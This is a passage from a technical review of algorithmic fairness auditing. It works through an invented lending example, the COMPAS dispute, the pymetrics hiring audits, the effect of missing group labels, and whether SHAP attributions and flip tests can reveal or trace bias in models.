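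The crude input also determines how much the model amplifies the gap in base rates. Since 80% of approved applicants and 50% of refused ones would repay, a group with selection rate *s* has a base rate of *p* = 0.8*s* + 0.5(1 − *s*), so *s* = (*p* − 0.5)/0.3. Each percentage point of difference in base rates therefore produces a difference of more than three percentage points in approval rates.

A lender could pass the other tests without predicting repayment at all. Suppose it gave out the same 900 loans by lottery. On average, 45% of every group would get one, whether or not they would repay, so the selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates would all be equal. Predictive parity would fail, because 68% of A's borrowers would repay but only 59% of B's. About 572 of the 900 loans would be repaid, instead of 720. A lottery is the extreme case of what *Fairness Is Not Enough*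 warns is an "illusion of neutrality", in which a screening tool appears unbiased because it screens badly.

### The COMPAS dispute

Chouldechova used her equation to address a public argument over COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Race is not one of its inputs. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely to have a low-risk score.

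Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the scores satisfied predictive parity. Flores and colleagues, who also criticised ProPublica's analysis, showed that the scores were well calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended about equally often in each group.

Chouldechova reanalysed the records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants and found that both sides' figures were correct. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and it had predictive parity when the cutoff for "high risk" was 4 or higher on its 10-point scale. But its error rates differed between the two groups at every cutoff. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, so any cutoff with predictive parity had to produce some imbalance in error rates.

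*The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) points out that, in the same data, COMPAS also rated Black defendants high-risk too often and White defendants too rarely, compared with how often each group reoffended. Similarly, the lender approves 88 people from A for every 100 who would repay, but only 51 from B.

These analyses assume that the recorded outcome is accurate. If police are more likely to arrest one group for the same conduct, rearrest records will exaggerate that group's base rate, and none of the rates calculated from those records will measure what they are supposed to.

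### Choosing a measure

Since a model often cannot pass every test, auditors need a reason to choose one over another. A fairness framework provides a set of measures and a procedure for choosing among them. The choice depends mostly on whether the decision brings a benefit or a penalty, who suffers from each kind of error, and whether the auditor can observe the true outcome.

Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and university admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predictions of crime. False positive rates matter where a high-risk score brings a harsher penalty. Suppose a high-risk score adds a year to a sentence, and 40% of the people in one group who would not reoffend receive one, compared with 20% in another group. Among people who would not reoffend, those in the first group will serve 0.2 years more on average.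 The same gap would mean something different if a high-risk score brought extra help, as it does with some tools for supervising people after a conviction.

The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a future offender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as harmful as a false positive. Someone who accepts the higher figures would set a low cutoff for "high risk" and accept more false positives, which fall unequally on the two groups.

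In hiring, predictive parity means that the men an employer hires are as likely to be skilled as the women it hires. It is an odd measure to rely on alone because it ignores the skilled people the employer rejected. An employer could satisfy it while hiring nearly all the skilled men who applied and very few of the skilled women. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using one alternative, equal false positive rates, as a measure of fairness.

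For the lender, equal opportunity seems the best choice, because the error that most harms applicants is refusing someone who would have repaid. But to estimate the true positive rate, the lender would have to lend to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, at some cost. Otherwise the auditor has to use selection rates, which don't distinguish applicants who would repay from those who wouldn't.

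### What pooling can hide

After choosing a measure, an auditor has to decide which decisions to count together. This choice made a large difference in the case of pymetrics, a company whose hiring software outsiders have examined unusually closely.

Applicants to pymetrics's clients played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the client's existing employees from other people in the pymetrics database by how they played. The model then labelled each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend". Employers were unlikely to look further at applicants labelled "do not recommend".

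In 2020 pymetrics paid for an outside audit, described in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021). The payment was a grant to the auditors' university, made before they delivered their findings, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. The auditors examined the company's code and the files from seven completed models, with full data for one of them. They confirmed that the models did not use race or sex as inputs and that the code correctly tested the four-fifths rule before deployment. They also fed the code manipulated training data, but could not get a biased model past the test. They concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit, with qualifications.

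By agreement, the auditors did not question the choice of the four-fifths rule or look at combinations of race and sex. They did not assess whether the games predicted performance at work. They examined only the pre-deployment test, which used a sample of past players. The sample typically had more than 10,000 people, with equal numbers from each demographic group. The auditors could not establish whether such a sample resembled the people who would apply for a given job. The company said it also tested models on real applicants after deployment, but the audit did not cover those tests.

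Bommasani and colleagues later obtained the results of 4,197,168 real applications, which about 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company provided the data but could not veto or edit the research.

When the researchers pooled all the applications, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The impact ratio was 0.90, above 0.8. Earlier research by pymetrics staff had pooled results in the same way and found no adverse impact. But an applicant competes for a particular job, and the Uniform Guidelines call for a separate analysis of each job. The researchers therefore repeated the test for each position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race.

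| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact, before correction | 75 (8.5%) | 136 (17.6%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| Positions with adverse impact, after correction | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions, after correction | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

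The correction is needed because testing hundreds of positions will turn up some apparent disparities by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg method ranks the results from strongest to weakest and requires stronger evidence than a single test would. It is designed to keep false alarms to no more than 5% of the positions it flags, on average, or about four of the 82. Bommasani and colleagues use the corrected figures as their main results, but note that the uncorrected ones may matter as much in practice because a regulator can investigate a single employer.

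The flagged positions attracted many applicants, so about a tenth of positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the flagged positions at the rate of the most favoured group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

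Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, explains the effect of pooling with an imaginary tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs. Suppose that each job has 100 Black and 100 White applicants:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
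|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 | 60 | 1 |
| Finance job | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1 |

The pooled figures are equal, but a Black applicant for the finance job gains nothing from the warehouse job's preferences.

The earlier audit and the later study are consistent with each other. A model can pass on a sample of past players and still fail on applicants for a particular job. Seven models are also too few to reliably reveal a problem of this size. If 10.6% of positions have adverse impact on Black applicants, a random selection of seven would include no such positions about 46% of the time.

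However, splitting the data is not always the right response. In the lending example, the pooled figures show a gap that disappears when the data is split by postcode, the reverse of the hiring case. It disappears because the lender approves everyone from prime postcodes and nobody else, whichever group they belong to. Splitting the hiring data by job makes sense because applicants for the same job compete with each other, but postcode is the input whose use is in question. An auditor who compares only people with the same postcode assumes that postcode is a fair basis for lending.

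### Subgroups and missing labels

The choice of groups also affects the result. When Bommasani and colleagues combined race with sex, they found that 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, and 35.4% of Black men's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black men. The figure for Black applicants as a whole was 25.9%.

The software recommended 53.0% of Black women and 52.0% of Black men overall, so the increase does not mean that it generally treated Black women worse than Black men. Part of the increase may come from the method, which compares each group's rate with that of the most successful group. When an auditor divides people into more groups, the highest rate among them tends to rise, partly through chance, and this lowers every other group's impact ratio. Smaller groups also have too few applicants for testing in many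 positions. The researchers could test 772 positions for Black applicants but only about 660 for Black women.

However finely a fairness audit divides people into groups, it misses some patterns. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were not recommended for any of them, a higher share than if the ten results were independent. This is probably because pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for almost a year, so similar models kept judging the same performance. A fairness audit would not detect this if the people affected were spread evenly across races and sexes.

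Missing group labels are a more basic problem. Race was missing for 59.8% of the people in the pymetrics data, and the researchers did not try to guess it. They expect their figures to understate the total adverse impact, because they could not count applicants without labels and left out positions with too few labelled applicants. That seems right for the number of applications affected, but the selection rates could be too high or too low if people who reported their race performed differently from people who did not.

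Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, offer a way to calculate how much missing labels could matter. They collected 116 bias audits that companies had published under New York City's law on hiring tools, and 83% of these reported missing race or sex data. Suppose that *x* applicants have no label and that all of them belong to the group in question. Its true selection rate must then lie between two extremes:

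selected ÷ (applicants + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) ÷ (applicants + *x*)

Suppose the lender had another 350 applicants who did not state their group. If all of them belonged to B, its selection rate would be 300 ÷ 1,350 = 0.22 if the system rejected them all, and 650 ÷ 1,350 = 0.48 if it selected them all. With A's rate still at 0.60, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.80. Even a disparity as large as the lender's might just disappear if enough labels were missing.

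Most of the impact ratios in the New York audits were above 0.8, but 70% could have been below it under these assumptions. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing people probably don't all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that the missing people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%, which still leaves many reported passes in doubt.

The New York audits also had the pooling problem. The city's rules let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer could publish an audit containing few or none of its own decisions. Auditors disagreed about which comparison group to use. The denominator of the impact ratio is the highest selection rate, so the ratio should never exceed 1, but 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1.

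### Cause, justification and remedy

A careful audit can establish that a disparity exists, how large it is and whether chance could account for it. It does not establish the cause, because very different practices can produce the same figures. Suppose a second lender receives 600 applicants with prime postcodes from each group. It approves all of those from A, but openly rejects a random half of those from B because of their group. Like the first lender, it approves 600 people from A and 300 from B, and 80% of its borrowers in each group repay. Its selection rates, impact ratio and positive predictive values are identical to the first lender's, even though the first lender applies one rule to everyone.

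An auditor could tell the two apart by looking within prime postcodes, where only the second lender treats A and B differently. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, criticise standard audits for giving only numerical summaries of bias. Their method sends chosen cases to a model and learns which kinds of people the difference between groups is largest among. This narrows the search for a cause, but the auditor still has to find out why the model treats those people differently.

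An auditor can also miss unfair treatment when there is no overall disparity. Ferrara gives the example of a model that favours a group on one input and penalises it on another, so the effects cancel out. The group's selection rate looks normal, but some members lose out and others gain.

Whether a disparity is justified depends on facts outside the audit. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted success at work. They also could not tell whether a less discriminatory method would have met the employers' needs. They note that under US law, adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation but does not by itself make an employer's conduct illegal. The lender could argue that applicants from prime postcodes repay 80% of the time and others only 50%, while a critic could answer that refusing everyone outside those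 postcodes excludes 350 good borrowers in B and 200 in A.

The audit also leaves the remedy open. The lender could bring its impact ratio to 1 by refusing half of A's prime-postcode applicants. Nobody in B would gain, and A's true positive rate would fall from 0.71 to 0.35, below B's 0.41. Alternatively, it could approve 300 of B's applicants from other postcodes. B's true positive rate would rise to 0.66, but only 65% of B's borrowers would repay, so predictive parity would fail. Both changes would also treat people differently because of their group, which discrimination law often restricts. A new input that identified good borrowers outside the prime postcodes might avoid these problems, but the lender would have to look for one in data about applicants, because approval and repayment rates don't show whether one exists.

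## Can a model explanation show whether a system is biased?

Approval counts show that the invented lender favours group A, but not how its model reaches its decisions. An analyst can use a model explanation to examine the model itself and find out whether group membership plays any part. The answer depends partly on the explanation method, and even a correct answer doesn't establish whether the results are fair.

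### How SHAP assigns contributions

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a formula for dividing what a team wins among its members. SHAP applies the formula to a model's output for one person. The team members are the inputs, and the amount to divide is the difference between that person's output and the average output. The method starts with none of the person's inputs known, adds them one at a time, and records how much each one moves the expected output. The movement can depend on the order, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders:

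φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of input *i*, *d* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs. The term *v*(*S*) is the expected output when only the inputs in *S* are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, sets out Shapley's proof that this is the only formula that meets four conditions. First, the contributions add up to the whole difference. Second, two inputs that always have the same effect get the same contribution. Third, an input that never changes *v* gets zero. Fourth, if *v* is the sum of two functions, each input's contribution is the sum of its contributions for those functions.

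The calculation needs a value of *v* for every set of inputs, and 20 inputs can form more than a million sets. Software therefore usually estimates the result from a sample, although a fast method can calculate it exactly for models built from decision trees.

The lender's model ignores group, so the analyst has to treat group as a second input to give it a score at all. The two inputs, postcode and group, can be added in only two orders. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the model's average output is 0.45. For an applicant with a prime postcode, adding the postcode first raises the expected output from 0.45 to 1, and adding the group afterwards changes nothing. If the group is added first, the result depends on what the analyst assumes about the postcode while it is still unknown. SHAP has two main versions because there are two ways to make this assumption.

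### The interventional and conditional versions

The interventional version fills in the unknown postcode at random from all 2,000 applicants, whatever their group. Of these, 45% have a prime postcode, so the expected output stays at 0.45 once the group is known. Adding the postcode then raises it by 0.55. Adding the postcode first gives the same result, so postcode is credited with +0.55 and group with 0.

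The conditional version draws the unknown postcode only from applicants who share the inputs already known. Among members of A, 60% have a prime postcode, so learning that the applicant belongs to A raises the expected output from 0.45 to 0.60:

| Order of adding inputs, approved member of A | Postcode | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode first | +0.55 | 0 |
| Group first | +0.40 | +0.15 |
| Average | +0.475 | +0.075 |

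The same calculation for all four kinds of applicant gives:

| Applicant | Decision | Interventional: postcode | Interventional: group | Conditional: postcode | Conditional: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, prime | Approve | +0.55 | 0 | +0.475 | +0.075 |
| B, prime | Approve | +0.55 | 0 | +0.625 | −0.075 |
| A, other | Refuse | −0.45 | 0 | −0.525 | +0.075 |
| B, other | Refuse | −0.45 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.075 |

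In the conditional version, group gets a score even though the model never uses it. This doesn't violate Shapley's condition about inputs with no effect, because that condition applies to *v*, and *v* changes when the group becomes known.

An analyst would use the interventional version to ask how the output would change if someone changed only one input, and the conditional version to ask how learning an input's value changes what to expect from the model. So the lender can truthfully report that its model doesn't use group, and a critic can be equally right that an applicant's group helps predict the decision.

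### Which version to use

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this disagreement the "indirect influence" debate. According to the paper, some researchers, such as Adler and colleagues, welcome a score for an input that the model ignores, because the input may still influence the output through other inputs. Others, such as Merrick and Taly, find such a score paradoxical.

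*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives an example much like the lender's, in which a model returns the first of two correlated inputs. The interventional version assigns zero to the second input, while the conditional version assigns it a nonzero value, which the paper considers misleading. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application.

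Both versions also have practical problems. The interventional version can combine inputs that never occur together, such as 30 years of employment and an age of 20, and the model's output for such a person may mean little. The conditional version avoids this, but the analyst has to estimate how the inputs relate to each other, which is hard when there are many inputs.

The interventional version seems more useful alongside a fairness audit because it adds information the audit lacks. In the lending example, the conditional score for group, +0.075, is half the difference between A's approval rate of 0.60 and the average of 0.45, so an auditor with the approval counts could already have calculated it.

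The score also depends on whom the applicant is compared with. A refused applicant's postcode gets −0.45 when the analyst compares the applicant with everyone, −0.30 with group B alone, and −0.60 with group A alone. All three scores are correct. Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who publishes such scores state the version and the comparison.

Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. When two methods ranked the inputs behind the same prediction, the median correlation between the rankings was below 0.5. A single list of "most important inputs" is therefore weak evidence until the analyst specifies what the scores measure.

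### The flip test

A flip test is a more direct way to answer the interventional question. The analyst changes only a person's protected attribute and checks whether the decision changes. If the lender's analyst did this for all 2,000 applicants, no decision would change.

Some real models change their predictions when only a person's race is changed. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) trained a model to predict reoffending from the COMPAS records, with race as one of its inputs. Switching a person's race between Black and White flipped the prediction in 23 of about 1,000 test cases. All 23 were close calls, with the model's confidence averaging 52%. A flip test that checks only final decisions can therefore miss small effects of race on the scores of people whose predictions stay the same.

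A more serious weakness is that the test holds the other inputs fixed. When the analyst moves an applicant from group B to group A, the applicant keeps the same postcode, although members of A are twice as likely to have a prime one. Deck and colleagues criticise flip tests for ignoring such links. They also cite Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who doubt that changing a person's sex "alone" makes sense, because some traits that analysts treat as effects of sex are part of what the category means in society.

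A model that doesn't take the protected attribute as an input automatically passes a test that flips that attribute. The lender's actual model accepts only a postcode, so there is nothing to flip, and the test only confirms that the attribute isn't an input, which the list of inputs already showed.

### Why a low attribution does not establish group fairness

Deck and colleagues point out that a low attribution to a protected attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for group fairness, although some researchers have treated it as a guarantee of demographic parity. Comparing three lenders shows why. The first is the original lender. The second, from the discussion of audits, receives 600 applicants with prime postcodes from each group but rejects a random half of those from B because of their group. The third has the same applicants as the first and approves the same people, but it also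 approves 300 of the 700 applicants from B who live outside the prime postcodes.

| Lender | Approval rate, A | Approval rate, B | Interventional contribution of group | Flip test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 30% | 0 for everyone | No decision changes |
| Rejects half of B's prime applicants | 60% | 30% | +0.20 for A and −0.20 for B, in prime postcodes | Decisions change |
| Approves 300 more from B | 60% | 60% | −0.18 for A and +0.15 for B, in other postcodes | Decisions change |

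The second and third lenders choose some applicants at random, so their attribution scores explain an applicant's chance of approval. The original lender's attribution for group membership is zero, but its approval rates for the two groups differ by 30 percentage points, so a low attribution does not guarantee demographic parity. A low attribution is not necessary for demographic parity either, because the third lender achieves parity by using group membership.

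Differences in base rates and proxies such as postcode both contribute to this mismatch. When groups differ in how often they truly qualify, a developer who wants equal selection rates may have to use group membership deliberately, as the third lender does.

Using a protected attribute can also improve predictions for a disadvantaged group. Deck and colleagues give the example of standardised tests for university applicants. Some families can afford coaching and repeat attempts, so the same score may predict different results at university for different groups. A model that ignores group membership has to treat a given score the same way for everyone, which is likely to suit the majority better.

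This does not make the second lender's rule acceptable. But showing that a model "relies on race" is not enough to show that the reliance is wrong, which takes a further argument. If a report finds that the model does not rely on race, it is still necessary to check the approval rates.

### The case for explanations

The second lender is also the best argument for using explanations. The usual audit figures do not distinguish it from the original lender, but the attribution scores do, because group contributes 0.20 for one lender and nothing for the other.

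Many of the articles that Deck and colleagues reviewed rely on this idea. Outcome measures compare only results, while explanations may give some insight into the process that produced them. Approval rates, for example, cannot show whether a lender applies a harsher rule to one group, which may be wrong in itself. Explanations may also reveal offsetting effects, which Ferrara warns an overall comparison can hide. Some methods go further and attribute a share of the gap between groups to each input.

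Deck and colleagues accept that explanations concern process more than outcomes, but object that researchers usually reduce a fair process to whether the model uses a protected attribute. They cite the psychologist Gerald Leventhal, who in 1980 listed six elements of a fair procedure: consistency, accuracy, ethicality, representativeness, suppression of bias, and the ability to correct mistakes. Explanations may sometimes help suppress bias, but correcting mistakes requires something else, such as an appeals process.

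Cynthia Rudin argues that methods like SHAP reveal little about how a model decides, because they relate inputs to outputs without showing the steps in between. On this view, only a model that people can read directly gives a true account of how it decides. That standard seems too strict for judging whether a system is biased. A score of −0.20 for belonging to group B is good evidence that the second lender treats the groups differently, even if it shows nothing about the program's internal steps.

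Deck and colleagues sorted what their 175 articles promised into seven claims, namely that explanations:

- help to achieve fairness in general
- let people report on formal measures of fairness
- let people find the sources of unfairness
- let people reduce unfairness
- inform human judgements of fairness
- make people see a system as fairer
- let people build their own idea of fairness into a system

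They found that many of these claims were vague about the kind of fairness involved, gave no reason why it mattered, or exceeded what the methods could do. They objected to the sixth claim because an explanation that makes a biased system seem fairer does harm. The aim, they argued, should be for people to see a system as fair only when it is.

The critique is convincing against broad claims, but it doesn't rule out narrower ones, such as the claim that attributions can be used to check whether a particular model depends on words about race. Its main literature search dates from September 2022, and later experiments have tested some narrower claims directly.

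### Experiments on hate speech detection

The most extensive of these experiments concerns programs that label online comments as toxic or not. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 variants of explanation methods on five language models and two collections of comments. It examined bias by race, gender and religion, and tested three uses of explanations: finding individual biased predictions, choosing the fairest of several models, and reducing bias during training.

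They measured unfairness in individual predictions with a graded flip test. They replaced the words for one group in a comment with the words for another, such as "black" with "white", and recorded how much the model's confidence in its original verdict changed. They then noted the largest score that the explanation of the original prediction gave to any group word. If explanations reveal bias, comments with high scores on those words should also show large changes in the flip test.

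The table gives the correlations for race on one of the two collections. BERT is a small language model that the researchers trained for this task, and Qwen3-4B is a larger one that they only instructed to do it. The last column comes from a separate test with human auditors.

| Explanation method | BERT | Qwen3-4B | Human auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, size only | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.433 |
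| Occlusion, with direction | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.342 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.402 |
| Gradient × input, size only | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.123 |
| Gradient × input, with direction | 0.30 | 0.17 | −0.078 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.254 |

Occlusion removes a word and records how the output changes. Attention scores come from the weights a model gives to words as it processes a text. Gradient × input estimates how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's internal representation. KernelSHAP is the common sampling method for estimating SHAP values. "Size only" means the score ignores whether the word pushed the model towards or away from its verdict.

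Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations can effectively detect biased predictions. The BERT results support this for the better methods. The best correlation for Qwen3-4B, 0.32, is much weaker and would leave an auditor with many false alarms and missed cases. KernelSHAP did poorly on both models, so the best-known method is not necessarily the best one for finding bias. Occlusion's success is less surprising, because removing a group word and checking how the output changes is close to what the flip test does.

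Explanation methods that did better on standard tests of faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects what drives the model, were not consistently better at finding bias. With BERT, for example, the version of gradient × input that keeps the direction was more faithful than the size-only version, but its correlation with unfairness was lower (0.30 versus 0.49).

In the human test, six auditors read 48 comments with the explanations and rated from 1 to 5 how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings matched the flip test best when the explanations came from the size-only version of occlusion. They found explanations from the size-only version of gradient × input easiest to interpret, but these helped them much less. The exact ranking is uncertain with so few auditors, but the result is a reason not to choose an explanation method by how much users like it.

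Explanations were unreliable for choosing between models. The researchers had seven versions of each smaller model, including six modified to reduce bias, and four ways of instructing each larger one. They ranked these candidates by how much their explanations relied on group words, and compared the results with rankings from running the flip test on a few hundred sample comments. No explanation method consistently matched the flip test, which often took less computation and ranked the larger models' candidates perfectly, though ranking only four candidates is not a very demanding test. The researchers suspect that methods for reducing bias also change how attribution scores behave, so that scores from different models are no longer comparable.

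In training, explanations were more useful. The researchers added a penalty to the quantity that the model learns to minimise:

total loss = task loss + α × reliance on group words

The number α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty narrowed gaps in false negative rates most consistently, usually with little loss of accuracy. The explanations improved the model, but the researchers chose α by measuring accuracy and fairness directly on separate data. They think this is why they succeeded where an earlier study, which chose α for accuracy alone, did not.

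These results concern the flip test, and the same experiments show that a model can improve on it while its group fairness gets worse. One way to reduce bias is to add copies of the training comments with the group words swapped. For race, this cut BERT's average change in the flip test from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points. But the gap between the two racial groups' false negative rates grew from 10.0 to 18.5 points, and the gap in false positive rates from 0.5 to 5.9. Neither explanations nor the fairness measures from the sample comments predicted better than chance which models would have the smallest group gaps.

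### Explanation quality as a sign of fairness

A related shortcut would be to treat good explanations as a sign of a fair model. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested this on 11,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The model, LegalBERT, predicts which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights an applicant has accused a state of violating. The researchers trained it with and without a penalty meant to counter stereotypes about warmth and competence, and repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

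One study measured the quality of SHAP explanations by keeping only the highest-scoring words in a document and checking how much the model's prediction changed. A small change means the explanation picked out the words that mattered.

| Average over five seeds | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in prediction rates by gender | 0.149 | 0.156 |
| Gap in prediction rates by ethnicity | 0.119 | 0.117 |
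| Movement when only the top 5% of words remain | 0.128 | 0.170 |

The explanations became less faithful for every seed, while the gaps between groups and the model's overall performance barely changed. A control with randomly paired words had the same effect, so the stereotypes were not responsible. An auditor who looked only at the explanations might have wrongly inferred that the model's fairness had changed too.

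The study has two important limits. The researchers identified groups by keywords, which put 931 of the 1,000 test documents in one group of the gender comparison. The penalty also never made the model fairer, so they could not test whether explanations would have changed if it had. Their result is compatible with that of Wang and colleagues, who asked whether scores on particular words reveal bias, not whether explanations are good in general.

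### Do explanations help people judge fairness?

Even an accurate explanation is useful only if people draw the right conclusion from it. In the experiment by Dodge and colleagues, 160 online workers in the United States rated the fairness of predictions about reoffending. Half saw predictions from the model trained on the original records, and half from a model trained on records that the researchers altered to reduce racial bias.

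Each participant saw one of four styles of explanation. Two described the model as a whole, either by listing the influence of each input or by giving statistics about the training data. The other two explained the individual prediction, either by describing similar past cases or by listing changes that would have flipped it. In the last style, a participant might read that a Black defendant would have been predicted to be low-risk if he had been White.

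Participants rated the original model as less fair than the altered one. They also gave lower ratings to cases in which changing the person's race would have flipped the prediction, and explanations of the individual case made this difference clearer. The flip style showed this difference most clearly, but only to participants who already thought using race was unfair. About a third of participants thought using race was fair or were neutral, and they did not rate the original model as less fair.

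Such an explanation could not expose the original lender, because it would mention only the postcode.

Other studies suggest that explanations can reassure people without good reason. Deck and colleagues describe one, by Angerschmid and colleagues, in which explanations could increase trust and perceived fairness even when the scenario presented the system as unfair. In another, by Shulner-Tal and colleagues, people's views of fairness depended mainly on whether the outcome was favourable. People may not even read explanations closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants did not read every explanation in detail, contrary to the study's initial assumption.

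One response is to show people the bias itself instead of the reasons for a prediction. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts to decide whether to grant parole. Each person decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's bias between Black and White candidates. The chart also showed how much each input contributed to that bias.

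| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average gap in accuracy between Black and White candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap expected by chance | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions significantly fairer than those people made alone. They report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the different numbers of decisions, but those differences could still explain the entire improvement in this measure. Someone who decides eight cases judges only four candidates of each race, so one extra mistake moves the gap by 25 percentage points. The chance figures in the table, which assume a person is right 60% of the time whatever the candidate's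 race, fall about as much as the observed gaps do.

The charts were also random, because the researchers had no real model to explain. The experiment could therefore test whether a warning about bias changes people's behaviour, but not whether an accurate explanation helps them find a biased system. Participants found the charts harder to use. When asked which group the AI's bias disadvantaged, they answered correctly 60% of the time.

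### Audits that rest on explanations alone

Developers can make a discriminatory model's after-the-fact explanations look innocuous. An auditor therefore cannot clear a system of bias from such explanations alone, especially if the developer supplied them. The auditor also needs the system's decisions, labelled by group, and preferably a way to query the model directly.

A refused applicant is in an even weaker position. Deck and colleagues cite a proof by Le Merrer and Trédan that someone who receives a single explanation from a remote system cannot tell whether it is truthful. They also cite an experiment by John-Mathews which suggests that companies have an incentive to choose the explanation least likely to provoke complaints.

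An explanation that suggests bias is more credible than one that suggests fairness, because a developer has little reason to fake evidence against its own model. If an interventional score shows that race lowers some people's chances, an auditor has good reason to investigate further. A score of zero from the same method is much weaker evidence of fairness, because the original lender would also get a zero.

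## How can a measured disparity be traced to its cause?

The invented lender approves 60% of applicants from group A and 30% from group B. To find out why, an investigator can look at the model's inputs, the causal links between group membership and the decision, the training records, or the outcome the model predicts. Each search needs different evidence, and some causes show up in only one search.

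### Splitting the gap among the inputs

One person's SHAP contributions add up to the difference between that person's output and the average output. Averages add up in the same way. An analyst can therefore average each input's contribution φᵢ over the members of each group, and the differences between the averages will add up to the gap:

mean output in A − mean output in B = Σ (mean φᵢ in A − mean φᵢ in B)

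In the interventional version, a prime postcode contributes +0.55 to the lender's decision and any other postcode −0.45. The group averages are:

- **Group A:** 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × (−0.45) = +0.15
- **Group B:** 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7 × (−0.45) = −0.15

The difference is 0.30, so postcode accounts for the whole gap in approval rates. The analyst needs only query access to the model, a sample of applicants and their groups. If the analyst also has true outcomes, they can use the same method to split the gap in true positive rates. Among applicants who would repay, postcode contributes +0.26 on average in A and −0.04 in B, so it again accounts for the whole gap of 0.30.

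Lenders with identical audit figures can differ in this split. The second lender from the earlier sections receives 600 prime-postcode applicants from each group and rejects a random half of those from group B.

| Lender | SHAP version | Gap due to postcode | Gap due to group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Interventional | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Original | Conditional | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
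| Rejects half of B's prime applicants | Either | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The conditional version reassigns half of the original lender's gap to group membership. Readers who do not know which version they are seeing may take the 0.15 for open discrimination.

An analyst can also miss a disparity by splitting the gap in average scores instead of the gap in decisions. In an example adapted from *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023), a model's scores are −1 or +1 in one group and −2 or +2 in the other, each equally often. Both groups average zero, so there is no gap in average scores to split. But a lender that approved scores above 1.5 would accept half of the second group and nobody from the first. Group membership gets a SHAP value of zero, even with conditional SHAP.

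### Predicting the group from the explanations

Mougan and colleagues compare the whole pattern of contributions instead of the averages. They divide the data into three parts and train the model on the first. They then calculate SHAP contributions for each person in the second part and train another model, the "inspector", to predict the person's group from these contributions, leaving out that of the protected attribute itself. They measure the inspector's AUC on the third part and use a significance test to check whether a value above 0.5 could be due to chance.

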